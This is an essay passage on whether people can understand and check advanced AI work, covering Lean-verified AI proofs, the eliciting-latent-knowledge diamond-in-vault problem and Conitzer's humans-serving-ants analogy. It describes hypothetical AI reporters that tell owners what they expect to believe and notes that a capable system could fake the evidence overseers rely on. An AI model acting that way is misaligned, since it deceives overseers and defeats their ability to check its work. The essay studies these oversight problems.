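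Other proofs are still mostly opaque. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code, which nobody will ever read in full. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) discusses two proofs that the permanent of a matrix (a sum of products of its entries) is much harder to compute than the similar-looking determinant. He had so far understood little of them, but he recognised that they end with a diagonal argument, the method Cantor used to show that any list of real numbers is incomplete. He thought Lean had certified them to a higher standard than journals normally demand.

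People can also understand a subject well and still miss errors in an argument about it. In 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo, experts on the invariant subspace problem, announced a positive solution to it. A few days later someone found a gap in their proof, and they withdrew the paper. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to translate a published proof in quantum complexity theory into Lean, and had to correct some of the proof's conditions and error estimates.

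### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean certifies only the theorem that someone has typed into it. If I define "prime" as "odd and greater than one", Lean will accept my proof that nine is prime. To notice the mistake, you have to read the definition and know what a prime number is.

The invariant subspace problem shows why this matters. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read found transformations with no invariant subspace in some *Banach spaces*, a broader class than Hilbert spaces that includes spaces without a normal notion of angle. If Anthropic's Lean files had used the broader definition by mistake, Lean would have certified a 40-year-old result. Anthropic acknowledges that no machine checks whether the theorem in Lean is the one in the paper, and it lists some differences between the two, such as the kind of limit used in the construction. In *GCY's audit of the claimed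 counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself therefore traced the definitions back to Lean's standard mathematical library and confirmed that the theorem is about Hilbert spaces. It also ran the proof through three separate checkers.

Reading the definitions is usually much less work than reading the proof. Another of OpenAI's October results is that if we colour every point of the plane with five colours, two points exactly one unit apart will always share a colour. Its Lean proof has about 24,500 lines, but the theorem takes one line, and a schoolchild could understand it. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, says that people need to be able to read formal mathematics even if AI writes it, and points out that a reader can click on a term to see its definition.

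That would be no help if the definition were too complicated to understand. Suppose the Martians define "gloobish number" in ten million lines of Lean and prove that every gloobish number is even. Lean could verify the proof, and we could infer that any particular gloobish number is even. But we would have no idea why anyone would single out these numbers. Katz thought that English sentences could express propositions that none of their human readers would grasp, and the Martians' theorem would be one. The mathematician Bessis recalls in *The fall of the theorem economy* that the hard part of one of his results was finding a framework in which he could easily express it. The proof was straightforward once he had the right definitions, but Lean can't check whether a definition is a good one.

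### The diamond in the vault

People may also understand a claim perfectly but be unable to check it. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, described such a problem, which they called *eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault, using machinery too complicated for the owners to follow. The owners watch the diamond through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the lens. The system might represent the theft internally, since it has to predict what its machinery will do, but the owners would still see a diamond on their screen.

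The owners therefore want to train a *reporter*, a program that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases in which they know the answer. They might end up with a *direct translator*, which finds whatever represents the diamond inside the system and reports on that, or a *human simulator*, which predicts what the owners would believe and gives that as its answer. Both answer every training question correctly, because the owners were right in all those cases. The two reporters disagree only when the owners would be fooled, and then the owners can't tell which answer is right.

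The owners could stage some thefts and check whether the reporter detects them, much as you secretly toss a coin before questioning the Martian. This would catch a program that simulates someone who sees only the camera's picture. But a program that simulates someone who also knows about the staged thefts would pass, and it would still fail if the thief used a trick nobody had anticipated.

Everyone in this story has the concept of a diamond. The owners only need to know what corresponds to it in the system's description of the world. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that even very advanced systems will probably represent tables and dogs much as we do, because there may be no better way to predict what counts as a dog. It suggests that unfamiliar concepts will be more common in physics and mathematics, and that a system could suddenly develop new concepts that break a translator that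 used to work. Suppose, for example, that the system replaces the diamond's atoms one by one. It could describe exactly what it had done, but the owners may never have considered whether the result would still be their diamond, and they would still have to decide what they had meant.

### Humans who work for ants

Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, thinks this difficulty would be much worse with a superintelligent system, because our concepts might fit most of its options poorly. Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could conceive of, so he imagines humans who serve ants and try to do what the ants want. In one story, the humans get great satisfaction from killing anteaters near the ants' colonies, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms to have more to kill. Some of the anteaters eat a lot of ants before they are killed. The ants would be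 horrified if they understood this, but they have no way to grasp what an anteater farm is.

The ants might try to prevent such disasters by allowing the humans only to give advice. The humans can then tell the ants where to find food but cannot explain infectious disease, and the ants are helpless when a fungus arrives. Or the ants might allow only actions they could recognise. The humans can then lead infected ants away from the colony but are not allowed to develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

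In Conitzer's last story, the humans try to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. A council decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts there is a fact about what the ants would want here, because ants that could understand the choice would be very different from real ones.

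Ants are an extreme comparison, since people can learn and ask for explanations. Conitzer considers the possibility that language, culture and help from AI will let human understanding keep growing, so that we could still contribute usefully to a superintelligent system's decisions. He finds this more plausible than the idea that no intelligence could go much further than ours, but it requires that nothing important is permanently beyond us. He does not see how anyone could be confident of that, and he suggests that our trouble grasping quantum physics intuitively may be evidence against it. Even if people could eventually learn the relevant concepts, a system's owners would be not much better off than the ants if learning them took ten years and the system had to decide today.

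### Is it enough to judge the results?

Perhaps people do not need to understand a system's reasons if they can judge its results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it brought down fevers. The city could test the Martians who warned it about its dam by asking them to predict which of a hundred existing dams will crack in the next ten years. If they were right about nearly all of them, the city would have good reason to take their advice, even if no engineer could follow their explanation. The city can also describe in ordinary words what it wants to avoid, such as flooded houses.

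Judging results would also avoid some of the ants' difficulties. The ants who allowed only recognisable actions had to do without the antifungal drug. If they had required only recognisable results, they could have let the humans try the drug on one colony and seen whether more ants survived there. They could even have discovered that something was wrong with the anteater farms, without having the concept of a farm, by counting the ants eaten instead of the anteaters killed.

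But they would have had to think of tracking that. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know, so they can't just ask experts for answers and ignore the reasons. Cohn is writing about mathematics, but the point applies at least as well to dams. The city might ask only whether the dam will hold, when it should also ask what the dam will do to the groundwater.

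The diamond shows another weakness of judging by results, since a capable system may be able to fake the evidence people rely on. Some results also come too late to be useful. A system's good predictions about ordinary dams are only limited evidence that it will be right about a very unusual one, and if that dam fails, the city can't try again. Judging by results therefore works best when people can start with small trials, measure the outcome in a way the system can't influence, and undo any harm. The graph test has all these advantages, because you set the questions, keep the coin hidden and lose nothing if the Martian fails.

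Even if the ants could measure perfectly whether travellers came back alive and well fed from a journey at close to the speed of light, they could not use those measurements to decide whether the journey was worth making.
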